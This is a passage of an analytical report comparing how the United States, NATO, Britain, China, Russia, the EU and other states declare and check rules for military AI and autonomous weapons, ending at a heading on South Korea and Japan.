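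Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to the pace of the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his argument that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire as well as civilian harm. He added that the United States might lose access to an ally's bases after one such incident, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to civilian harm, and how the update would deal with software that recommends targets. His case doesn't depend on sympathy for arms control, because a careful review also protects the army that conducts it.

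On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write the existing review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

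The record-keeping clause matters most for verification. With a log of why a system chose a target, an investigator could at least ask whether the operator had enough information to judge. But the clause is part of a committee's draft, which is not binding. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its clauses are conditions on a build-up it supports.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from a GAO audit that the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month. Its services and agencies do most of the implementation themselves, but they were supposed to turn to this office for support. In August 2025 the Pentagon had also moved its chief AI officer down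 a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for getting new technology built.

### NATO's six principles and who follows them up

NATO's 2021 principles match the Pentagon's on most points of conduct but are less specific about who must act. Most of them set requirements for "AI applications", which will be lawful and understandable and have well-defined uses. The strategy commits the allies and NATO to bringing this about but doesn't specify which ministry or commander must do what. Nor does it identify who holds the "clear human responsibility" it promises. Testing across the life cycle is again the closest the principles come to specifying when something must be done, but NATO leaves it to "NATO and/or national" certification procedures, so an ally can use whatever procedure it already has.

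No court or penalty enforces an ally's political promise to follow the strategy. NATO can apply the principles directly to systems it buys and runs itself. But most of the alliance's forces and weapons belong to its members, and for those NATO has to rely on national rules.

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which allied defence ministers established in October 2022, follows up on the principles. Its first task was to develop a certification standard to help those running new AI projects apply the principles. A common standard would be valuable because it would let allies mean the same thing by "reliable". But the board is a forum for guidance and has no authority to inspect a member's forces.

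The revised strategy of July 2024 restated the six principles, called for an alliance-wide set of facilities and methods for testing AI, and gave more attention to generative AI and adversaries' use of AI. Shared testing could help verification more than a seventh principle would have, because when one ally runs a test at another's facility, both can see the results. However, the strategy does not require allies to submit any particular weapon for testing.

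### How Britain turned principles into duties

NATO members can add their own principles. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted five in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal directive with instructions for staff on applying them. Such publications use "must" for mandatory instructions.

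The duty to identify everyone whom a system affects and assess the effect on them illustrates the change. Liivoja notes that it goes well beyond existing law, which requires an assessment only where the technology may cause a kind of harm that the law aims to prevent. A British project team also has to consider, for instance, how a tool affects the ministry's own personnel. The task is clear and produces a document. The team also has to identify the people affected before it can assess the effects on them.

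JSP 936 also requires each major defence organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the policy. This gives NATO's "clear human responsibility" to an identifiable official. A parliamentary committee could ask who holds the post in the Royal Navy, a question with a definite answer, and request the assessments for a given project. It would still need the ministry's cooperation, and a completed assessment might be poor.

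This is only weak evidence that NATO's principles change what members do. Britain was implementing its own list, which has no heading for governability. That NATO principle covers detecting unintended behaviour and shutting a system down. The ministry can also revise JSP 936 without asking its allies, just as the Pentagon can revise its directive.

### The American case for national policy

Successive US administrations have preferred national rules and non-binding declarations to a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Their legal argument is that IHL already governs these weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that in Geneva in 2025 the United States held that human judgement and control are useful guidance for complying with the law but not existing legal requirements. On this view, a treaty requiring a given level of control would create a new obligation.

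American delegates have long argued that "appropriate" must remain flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond and is shooting at objects over open water. An officer planning a strike on a building in a town has more time and far more reason to use it. A rule strict enough for the strike in the town could prevent the crew from stopping the missiles in time. The directive therefore exempts certain defensive systems from senior review and requires it for most other autonomous weapons. The Defense Department could make this distinction because it knew which weapons it had.

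The US memorandum NSPM-11 also says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. A broad ban on autonomous weapons might therefore forbid more precise weapons while leaving less precise ones legal. The memorandum adds that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, a treaty without reliable verification would mainly restrain the states that intended to comply.

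In this account, existing national policy is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 revision as part of a commitment to responsible and transparent policy. Later that year, a spokesperson said the directive would let the department field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them.

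Critics accept that the law applies but doubt that a government should be the only judge of its own compliance. Human Rights Watch asks who decides what is "appropriate", and only the Pentagon does. The claim to transparency is only half right, because anyone can read the directive but the department won't discuss how it applies to any particular weapon. The competition argument can also support a treaty. If rivals do neglect human oversight, American rules cannot restrain them, but a treaty would at least give other states a standard to hold them to.

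The events of 2026 strengthened the critics' argument that American safeguards may not last. A safeguard that one president can order rewritten in 90 days does little to reassure other governments, even if the new version is good. But the content of the American policy is stronger than critics usually admit. The directive names officials and sets two fixed approvals, and no NATO principle or measure in the Political Declaration is nearly as specific. Negotiators who need everyone's consent would struggle to agree on that much detail. The Senate committee's draft would keep the detail and make it harder to undo, because the Pentagon can waive its own policy but could not waive a statute. Foreign governments would still have to rely on Congress to find out whether the Pentagon was complying and to tell them.

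## What have China and Russia declared?

China and Russia have published a good deal on military AI, but mostly for other governments. Their main texts are papers for the CCW and replies to the UN Secretary-General, which set out the international rules each government wants. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, contains instructions for the Pentagon's own staff. China has proposed a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons, while Russia sees no need for any new ban.

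### China's general principles

China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW that December, and later Chinese papers keep referring to it. It covers eight subjects, from strategic security to help for developing countries. Much of it states aims that few would reject, such as putting people's well-being first, but a few sentences describe conduct. They call on countries to train operators, set up an accountability mechanism, restrict the military use of AI data and avoid using technologies prematurely if they may cause serious harm. Weapon systems "must be under human control", and countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

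The first of those requirements can't be checked as worded because China does not define human control. An engineer could test whether a system can be suspended, but China asks only for efforts, so a ministry that tried and failed to fit a stop command would still have complied. The paper is also vague about who must act and when. It nearly always refers to "countries", sometimes "especially major countries", and it sets no deadlines and assigns nothing to any Chinese government office.

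The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about civilian AI. In its one sentence on armed forces, it calls on all countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Under its general provisions, which are more demanding, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. China's texts on military AI call for security, reliability and controllability but not traceability, which an investigator would need after a strike that went wrong.

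In April 2025 China replied to the UN Secretary-General's request for views on military AI. The reply, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), repeats the requirement of human control and adds that military AI should respect human dignity and human rights. It also proposes a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. Countries would write their own laws and ethical guidelines "based on their national conditions", so the proposal does not commit China to any particular test.

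China set out its own position more fully in its arms control white paper of November 2025. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) finds that Beijing now presents itself as a shaper of arms control rules. In the text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China says that it does not and will not engage in an AI arms race, but also that it is building up AI in its forces to meet its defence needs. It "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism", without saying that either exists.

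The same white paper is far more specific about other weapons. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It also supports a binding protocol with verification for biological weapons. So China does not object to inspection as such, but the paper's section on military AI proposes none. Inspectors know what to look for in a chemical plant, but nobody has settled what they should look for in targeting software, so the omission isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith.

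The openness China offers on AI concerns policy. At the third REAIM summit, in 2026, its delegate promised to "maintain policy transparency", according to the translation of the foreign ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China did not sign the summit's declaration. The official account gives no reason, but Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, attributed the decision partly to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and partly to China's wish to keep its freedom to develop and deploy military AI.

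China's language on human control became more absolute during 2026. In March a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI by saying that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him as also objecting to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". That objection would extend to decision-support systems, which China's papers on autonomous weapons barely discuss. But he was criticising American conduct and announced no rule for Chinese forces. In June the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's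 *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Taken literally, Shen's sentence would rule out any relevant weapon that operates outside human control for even a minute, but China has proposed a much narrower ban.

### The five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

China backed a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to a summary of *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW* (2016). China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) describes what such a law might prohibit. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

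Before addressing the ban, China's paper proposes limiting the discussion to "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". It excludes reconnaissance drones on the grounds that their autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. Two paragraphs later, however, it lists observation as one of those steps. This leaves unclear whether the discussion would cover a drone that finds targets for another weapon.

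China lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The first is **lethality**, which means that the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it. Nearly every armed system meets this criterion, although China does not explain how much is "sufficient". Jammers and software that only proposes targets don't meet it.

China defines **autonomy** as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task". The word "entire" makes this much stricter than the usual definition, which covers only the selection and engagement of targets. A weapon no longer meets China's criterion if an operator confirms the search area halfway through a flight. If the task begins with the order to launch, no weapon can meet the criterion, because a person gives that order.

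The third characteristic is **impossibility of termination**, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid this, since a weapon they can't recall may hit their own troops. A weapon with even one abort command falls outside the ban. The paper does not mention jamming, so a drone would presumably fall outside the ban even if the enemy could be expected to block its abort signal in most battles.

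**Indiscriminate killing** means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". IHL already prohibits the use of such a weapon. Since a weapon must meet every criterion to fall under the ban, the ban would cover only weapons that no state could lawfully use. It might still add to existing law, because a treaty can also forbid states to build or stockpile a weapon.

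The last characteristic is **evolution**. The weapon must learn from its surroundings by itself and expand its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". If engineers train the software and freeze it before delivery, the weapon doesn't qualify. A weapon that keeps learning in the field qualifies only if its capabilities grow beyond what its makers expected, which no ministry can know at the design stage. China acknowledged part of the problem by inviting more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

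China suggests a ban for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". In logical terms:

banned = lethal AND uncontrolled AND unstoppable AND indiscriminate AND evolving

A weapon that lacks any one of the five characteristics is outside the ban, however dangerous the other four make it. The table applies this test to five hypothetical weapons.

| Imagined weapon | Lethal | No human control throughout | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves beyond expectations | Banned? |
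|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Homing missile with no link to the ship that fired it | Yes | Arguable: the crew chose the target | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone that hunts tanks and obeys a recall order | Yes | Arguable: an operator can intervene | No | No | No | No |
| Gun that shoots anyone who crosses a line, with an off switch | Yes | Yes, unless someone uses the switch | No | Yes | No | No |
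| Swarm that learns new tactics in flight, attacks only vehicles and has no recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The mine and the swarm come closest to meeting all the criteria, with four characteristics each, although the mine contains no AI and China might well say that it is not a weapons platform. The swarm is probably the most alarming of the five, but it does not meet all the criteria because it chooses its targets. It is hard to think of a military reason to build a weapon that did meet them all, since nobody could control or stop it, it would kill without regard to its targets, and it would develop in ways its makers had not foreseen.

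The swarm would not be "acceptable" either, because nobody could suspend it. China says acceptable weapons are always under human control, can be suspended at any time and can comply with the basic principles of IHL. The swarm therefore fits neither class, and the paper proposes neither to ban nor to regulate it. Many of the weapons that worry other governments would also fit neither class.

Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, noted at the time that China presents its characteristics as a package, unlike some of the other two-part proposals. One of those proposals would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". A weapon could break that rule without being indiscriminate or learning anything.

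### A loophole or a first floor?

A sceptic would say that China wrote the criteria to exclude everything it might want to build, so that it could appear to support a ban without giving up any military capability. The rest of the 2022 paper offers some support for this view. In it, China warns that general prohibitions may undermine countries' legitimate defence, and it wants each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation". The ban is therefore the only part of the scheme that would bind China from outside, and it would cover almost no weapons.

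The more generous reading is that the criteria are a starting point, and that states might agree to ban the worst conceivable weapon now and widen the ban once they trust the process. China suggests the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol is also narrow, since it bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and leaves other military lasers legal. China also writes that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly" pose significant humanitarian risks, which doesn't imply that a weapon with four is harmless.

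Some Chinese scholars argue for a similar sequence. In remarks published by Fudan University, one of them, Sun, called for a minimum consensus on "the most dangerous lethal applications" rather than an abstract appeal for a total ban. But Sun wanted the resulting safeguards to be verifiable and based on "meaningful human control", a far more demanding standard than the five criteria.

China also writes that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon should "include but not limited to" the five. This phrase supports the generous reading less than it seems to. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban. States could widen it only by removing characteristics or by no longer requiring all of them.

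The loophole reading explains the wording better, because the ban would not outlaw the use of any weapon that is lawful to use today. But the wording doesn't establish what China intended, since a negotiator who needs the consent of the United States and Russia might sensibly open with the least controversial ban available. China's later actions are a better test, and its main papers of 2025 do not develop the criteria at all. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW calls for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and refers back to the general position paper of 2021. If China dropped the criteria on indiscriminate killing and evolution, it would be proposing a ban on lethal weapons that nobody controls or can stop. That would be a substantial new rule, and an offer to discuss it would be good evidence for the first-floor reading.

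### Russia's case against new limits

Russia has been more consistent than China and easier to understand. Russia (2018) wanted the Geneva experts to discuss only future weapons with "advanced" AI and to keep these weapons separate from highly automated systems already in service. In 2021 Russia said existing legal regulation was sufficient and IHL did not need modernising. Russia (2024) repeated that the law needs no adapting and supported further talks under a "discussion mandate".

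In its 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, Russia also defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Excluding ordnance seems to leave out missiles, and perhaps drones that destroy themselves on impact. Requiring that no operator be involved excludes most of the remaining systems. This requirement is as narrow as China's autonomy criterion, but Russia uses it to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole, whereas China uses its criterion to identify the ones it would ban.

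Russia does accept human control as "an important constraint" on weapons with AI. It then lists eight ways to exercise it, which appear in both its 2024 reply and the one that Russia sent in 2025:

- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates
- intervening in time and deactivating it
- testing it in real operating conditions
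- allowing only trained people to operate it
- controlling its production
- controlling its disposal

Several of these are sensible and resemble American rules. Directive 3000.09 also limits time and area and requires realistic testing. But Russia presents the list as ways states can exercise control, adds that this need not be "direct control", and leaves the "specific forms and methods" to each state. A state could call its factory quality checks human control. The commitment can't be checked as worded, because omitting any one item on the list would not be a breach.

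On deactivation, Russia says that a weapon's control system should allow for intervention by "a human operator or the upper-level control system". It does not say that a person must run the upper-level system, so one machine could presumably supervise another. Elsewhere in the same papers, Russia recommends a much better safeguard, continuous monitoring by an operator who can order an emergency stop, but lists it only as one possible way to reduce risk.

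Russia is more definite about responsibility, which it assigns to the official who sets the weapon's mission and orders its use. It says this official should have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. This identifies the responsible person by what they do, whereas NATO promises only "clear human responsibility". If Russia cooperated, an investigator could ask for the order and the official's training record, but whether the official's knowledge was "adequate" would remain a matter of opinion.

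Russia explains its position most fully in a working paper for the UN's June 2026 meeting on military AI. Russia (2026) argues that talks on restrictions are premature until states agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI. It calls the REAIM summits "destructive" because they let a small group write standards and then present them to everyone else. It also objects to "responsible" AI because nobody has settled who decides whether a state's use is responsible, or by what criteria.

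That question is fair, and Human Rights Watch asks much the same about "appropriate" levels of human judgement in the American directive. But Russia's own answer has the same weakness, because a state that chooses its own form of human control also judges whether that control is good enough.

Russia also wants to keep reliability, explainability and traceability out of the talks, arguing that they are subjective and have no basis in law. Yet the same paper lists reliability among the advantages of military AI and recommends increasing it as a means of human control. This undercuts the claim that the term is too subjective to use. Russia seems to object to other states making reliability a requirement, since it is willing to use the term to describe its own weapons.

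Russia correctly notes that Article 36 does not prescribe how to conduct legal reviews of new weapons or oblige a state to disclose the results. It would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice, but its 2024 reply adds that such exchanges should respect national security and trade secrets. Russia also wants to avoid "arbitrary international oversight", so under its approach outsiders would learn only what it chose to disclose.

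Russia makes a serious argument that AI can aim more accurately than a tired or frightened soldier, so limits on it could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States makes a similar case for precision. Russia also says that the law of war binds people rather than machines, and that people can be held to it whatever weapon they use. Accuracy is a reason to permit weapons that have proved accurate, but it doesn't explain why states should avoid agreeing on how to prove it.

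In June 2026 Russia's delegate was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. On 4 September the GGE, with Russia's agreement, adopted a text that includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which weakened the argument that states lack a common vocabulary. Russia welcomed the text at a preparatory meeting the following week but said that its position was unchanged. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is not an official record, the Russian delegate said that IHL applies fully, that he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide on the forms of human control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports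 that in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the review conference's final report.

### How far apart are they?

After China and Russia held talks in Beijing that covered military AI, the Russian foreign ministry emphasised the similarity of their approaches, according to The Decoder. The Chinese statement mentioned consultations on AI but not its military use.

| Question | China | Russia |
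|---|---|---|
| Is new law on autonomous weapons desirable? | Yes in principle, with a ban on weapons that have all five characteristics | No |
| Should states sort these weapons into classes? | Yes, into unacceptable and acceptable | No; it opposes dividing them into "bad" and "good" |
| Must humans control them? | Yes, all relevant systems at all times | Yes, but by means other than direct control if a state prefers |
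| Who chooses the measures? | Each state, for acceptable weapons | Each state |
| Do human rights belong in the discussion? | Yes; military AI should respect them | No; including them is "counterproductive" |
| Where should states discuss autonomous weapons? | In the CCW, by consensus | In the CCW, by consensus |

A mapping like UNIDIR's would list both countries as supporting human control and compliance with law, but would miss their disagreement in the first two rows. China's proposal depends on sorting weapons into classes, which Russia has told the UN at least twice that states should avoid. At the September meeting, China supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW a few minutes after Russia had argued against new restrictions.

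The difference has mattered less in practice because China also insists on consensus. As long as Russia withholds its consent, China can support new law without having to accept it. Both governments also object to technology controls that would restrict other countries' access to AI. Russia's suspicion of Western standards also has a motive beyond arms control. According to Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Russia's leadership ties the country's sovereignty and security to success in AI and wants to depend less on imported technology.

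### The missing directives

Neither government appears to have published an internal directive comparable to Directive 3000.09 or Britain's JSP 936. The nearest Russian document is a concept, only partly public, that Russia adopted in 2022 to guide its armed forces' work on weapons with AI. In its 2025 reply, Russia cites the concept's title and year but does not describe its contents. The reply names no official who must approve a weapon and no stage at which approval is due. Russia also says its legislation fully provides for the eleven Geneva guiding principles, but it does not identify the laws.

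China has told other governments what they should do about training, accountability and testing, but it has not published orders that require the same of its own forces. If China has set up the quality control system described in the white paper, that would be the obvious place for such orders.

Russia and China have not published a directive, but they may have detailed procedures that they keep secret, and some of those could be stricter than the American ones. Russia says that its armed forces have administrative documents and training programmes on IHL, including for new types of weapon. Publishing a directive also doesn't prove that a government follows it.

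A foreign diplomat cannot ask Beijing or Moscow whether the required officials approved a given weapon before fielding, because neither government has published a list of those officials or approvals. An American senator can ask this about the officials listed in Directive 3000.09. Other governments would also probably not find out if China or Russia relaxed an unpublished rule. When the White House ordered a rewrite of the American directive in June 2026, other governments could read the order and compare any new version with the old one.

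## What have the EU and other states declared?

The EU has no army, so it could not issue a directive like the Pentagon's. Its 27 members command their own forces and choose their own weapons, so most of the EU's declarations on military AI are diplomatic positions that all of them could accept. The main exception is a rule on how the EU spends its own defence money. This rule covers much less than the diplomatic positions but is easier to check.

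### Why the AI Act leaves out armed forces

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's main law on AI, but it doesn't apply to AI systems for military, defence or national security activities. Austria pointed this out in its reply to the UN Secretary-General, published in his 2025 report on military AI. The exclusion is largely because the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and normally require governments to agree unanimously on common defence policy. The Act's preamble adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

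The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who made it. If a company sells its military image-recognition software to a police force, that use falls under the Act. Austria suggested that the Act's method, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, might also suit military AI.

### What the members say together

The EU set out its common position in its *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, which it sent to the Secretary-General in 2025. The reply's two main commitments are that military use of AI must comply with international law, including human rights law, and that human judgement and control over the use of force "must always be retained". The second is stricter in tone than the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it allows no exception. But the EU did not define control or say who must exercise it, so the commitment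 can't be checked as worded.

Its wording for autonomous weapons is more flexible. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the European Union called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the setting. It also expected the CCW to deliver "concrete results by the end of 2026". The CCW's expert group agreed on a text in September 2026, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the parties only agreed to keep talking until 2028. The EU never said what would count as a concrete result, so these outcomes could be cited as proof either that the CCW met the deadline or that it missed it.

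The EU's military advisers are more concerned with using AI than with limiting it. The committee that represents the member states' defence chiefs called AI a "strategic asset" in advice published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2025). The service was also developing a roadmap for AI in foreign and security policy, which would be a natural place for working rules on the EU's own missions.

### Where the members divide

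Austria wants a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. France and Germany favour a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the others. Existing law forbids the use of weapons that cannot comply, so the regulations would matter more than the prohibition.

A two-tier approach is compatible with a treaty, because "two-tier" describes the content of the rules, not their legal form. Italy told the Secretary-General that it wanted both, in a new protocol to the CCW. EU members disagree about how soon to negotiate and whether to insist on binding rules.

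EU states differed on whether to call for negotiations at the CCW's preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues, and it asked for negotiations on a protocol. France said it could support negotiations but would work towards any mandate that enjoyed consensus. It also listed matters that experts still had to discuss, such as the legal review of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Germany looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument" but did not ask for negotiations. By November Austria, Belgium and Ireland, but not France or Germany, had joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in pressing for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog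 post based on the Guardian's reporting.

Germany has explained human control in more detail than the EU has. Its reply to the Secretary-General describes a "framework of human control", a set of steps that fix the limits within which a weapon's algorithm may operate. Under this framework, people could control a weapon by setting its limits in advance, without approving each strike. An inspector could ask to see the limits for a particular weapon, although Germany has not said how strict they must be.

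Despite the disagreement over a treaty, Austria and Germany jointly chair the Political Declaration's working group on oversight, where endorsing states share good practice.

### A condition on money

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) established the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion for joint defence research and development between 2021 and 2027. Under Article 10(6), the Fund cannot support the development of any product that international law prohibits. It also cannot pay companies to develop lethal autonomous weapons that offer no "possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The clause remained in force with the same wording after the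 EU amended the regulation in December 2025.

The clause is narrower than a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it requires only the "possibility" of control. A drone might have one mode in which an operator confirms each target and another in which it attacks alone. It could qualify for funding because control is possible, even if the army that buys it always uses the second mode.

The words "against humans" exclude weapons that attack only objects. But a drone that attacks tanks will usually kill the crews inside, and the Commission, the EU's executive, would have to decide whether that counts as a strike against humans.

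An express exception still allows the Fund to support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". A system that shoots down incoming missiles would probably be eligible anyway, because it doesn't target people. The exception matters more for a defensive system that might fire at human attackers, but the regulation doesn't specify what counts as defensive.

The regulation defines 24 terms, but "meaningful human control" is not among them. The Fund's condition is therefore no clearer on this point than the EU's diplomatic statements. It is easier to check because somebody has to apply it to a particular project before any money moves:

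1. The companies applying for a grant write an ethics self-assessment.
2. The Commission screens the proposal with the help of independent experts, and orders a fuller assessment where appropriate.
3. The Commission rejects proposals that are not ethically acceptable, and writes conditions for sensitive work into the funding agreement.
4. If the project changes in a way that may affect its eligibility, the companies must tell the Commission.

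Each step should leave a document that the Commission can see without inspecting an army. By contrast, checking that human control over force is "always retained" would require evidence from every operation. The funding condition is checkable with the applicant's cooperation. A company has a financial reason to cooperate because it loses the grant if it refuses to explain its design, whereas a government loses nothing by refusing to explain how its forces keep control of a weapon.

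The check may still be weak. ENAAT (2025), a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, argues that it relies too heavily on self-assessments, which it calls a "box-ticking exercise". This criticism is fair, because companies tend to describe their own controls generously. ENAAT adds that members of the European Parliament and the EU's ombudsman have raised concerns about transparency. The regulation does require the Commission to make its ethics procedures as transparent as possible and to cover them in an evaluation report, so critics can ask for both.

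The condition also applies only to the Fund's own money, so a member state can pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget. The EU does not own the products that the Fund helps to develop, and the regulation leaves export policy to member states. A company could therefore develop a drone with EU support and later add an uncontrolled attack mode at its own expense.

The clause could, however, become stricter without an amendment. The regulation's preamble, as given in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, makes the eligibility of new products subject to developments in international law. If states prohibited a class of autonomous weapons, the Fund could no longer support their development.

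### Brazil and Pakistan: the case for a treaty

Brazil has been among the most active supporters of a treaty. In September 2026 it told the preparatory meeting that the review conference could not simply extend the existing talks and should order negotiations on a binding protocol. A week earlier it had delivered a joint statement calling for negotiations on behalf of 47 states. Brazil regretted that the agreed text did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. These are positions on what international law should contain, and they do not set rules for Brazilian officers.

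Pakistan made a more specific proposal in its 2025 reply. It called for a CCW protocol that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons from operating without human control, and would also prohibit those that cannot comply with IHL. Either failing would be enough for a ban, whereas China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have five characteristics at once. But Pakistan did not define human control either, so negotiators would still have to decide how much to require.

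Pakistan is also unusual in proposing a way to collect information. It wants the General Assembly's disarmament committee to keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, based on what states volunteer, and it raises the possibility of a UN register of military AI applications. A voluntary register would give outsiders statements to compare with weapons seen at arms fairs or on the battlefield, although it would miss whatever states chose to hide.

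Some delegations object to new safeguards because the terms do not appear in existing IHL. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that Pakistan replied in March 2026 that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets the challenges of this century. This is a good reply to the objection, but it does not show that a particular safeguard would work.

The number of states counted as supporting a treaty depends on the question. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva group's draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its members. Midway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A state can want a treaty without accepting that draft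 as the starting point, so the increase does not necessarily mean that governments changed their minds.

### India, Israel and Türkiye: no treaty now

India's framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence dates from 2024, although India told the Secretary-General in April 2025 that it was still developing it. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Engineers could test a system for most of these if India set a standard for each. None of the headings covers human responsibility or the ability to switch a system off, which are both among the Pentagon's principles. India said separately that human judgement and oversight are "essential", but did not say who must exercise them.

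India accepts international talks on autonomous weapons but wants them to move slowly. In September 2026 it asked for a mandate with enough time for the experts to continue "in a structured and systematic manner". It warned against stigmatising the technology and stressed that states face different security conditions. A government that wants to avoid limits could use the same arguments to delay them indefinitely.

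But India also suggested that states use the Geneva group to discuss how they are implementing the agreed elements and the eleven guiding principles at home. This discussion would require no new law, and it would show which governments could describe a national procedure rather than only repeat the principle.

Israel's main commitment is to the Political Declaration, which it has endorsed. In its 2025 reply, it said that states must keep military AI within "a responsible chain of human command and control". That is weaker than requiring human control over the weapon itself, because a commander can be responsible for a system that chooses its own targets. Israel also listed practical measures, including legal reviews, appropriate care and oversight by senior officials. The list closely follows the Declaration but leaves out its measures on bias, auditable methods, training, testing and deactivation.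 Israel presented the listed measures as examples and remains committed to the whole Declaration, but the ones it left out include several of the easiest to check.

Israel told the September meeting that the agreed text left open the form of any future instrument and that it was ready to continue the discussion. In November, Israel opposed a binding treaty, along with Russia and the United States, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026).

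Türkiye is usually grouped with the opponents of a treaty, but its position is the least documented of the three. The Secretary-General's 2025 report contains no reply from Türkiye, and Türkiye did not speak in the September debate on the next mandate, though it had expressed reservations about the agreed text. As a NATO member, it shares the alliance's six principles, but these do not address whether autonomous weapons need a treaty, so they cannot explain its position on one.

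### South Korea and Japan: shared norms first

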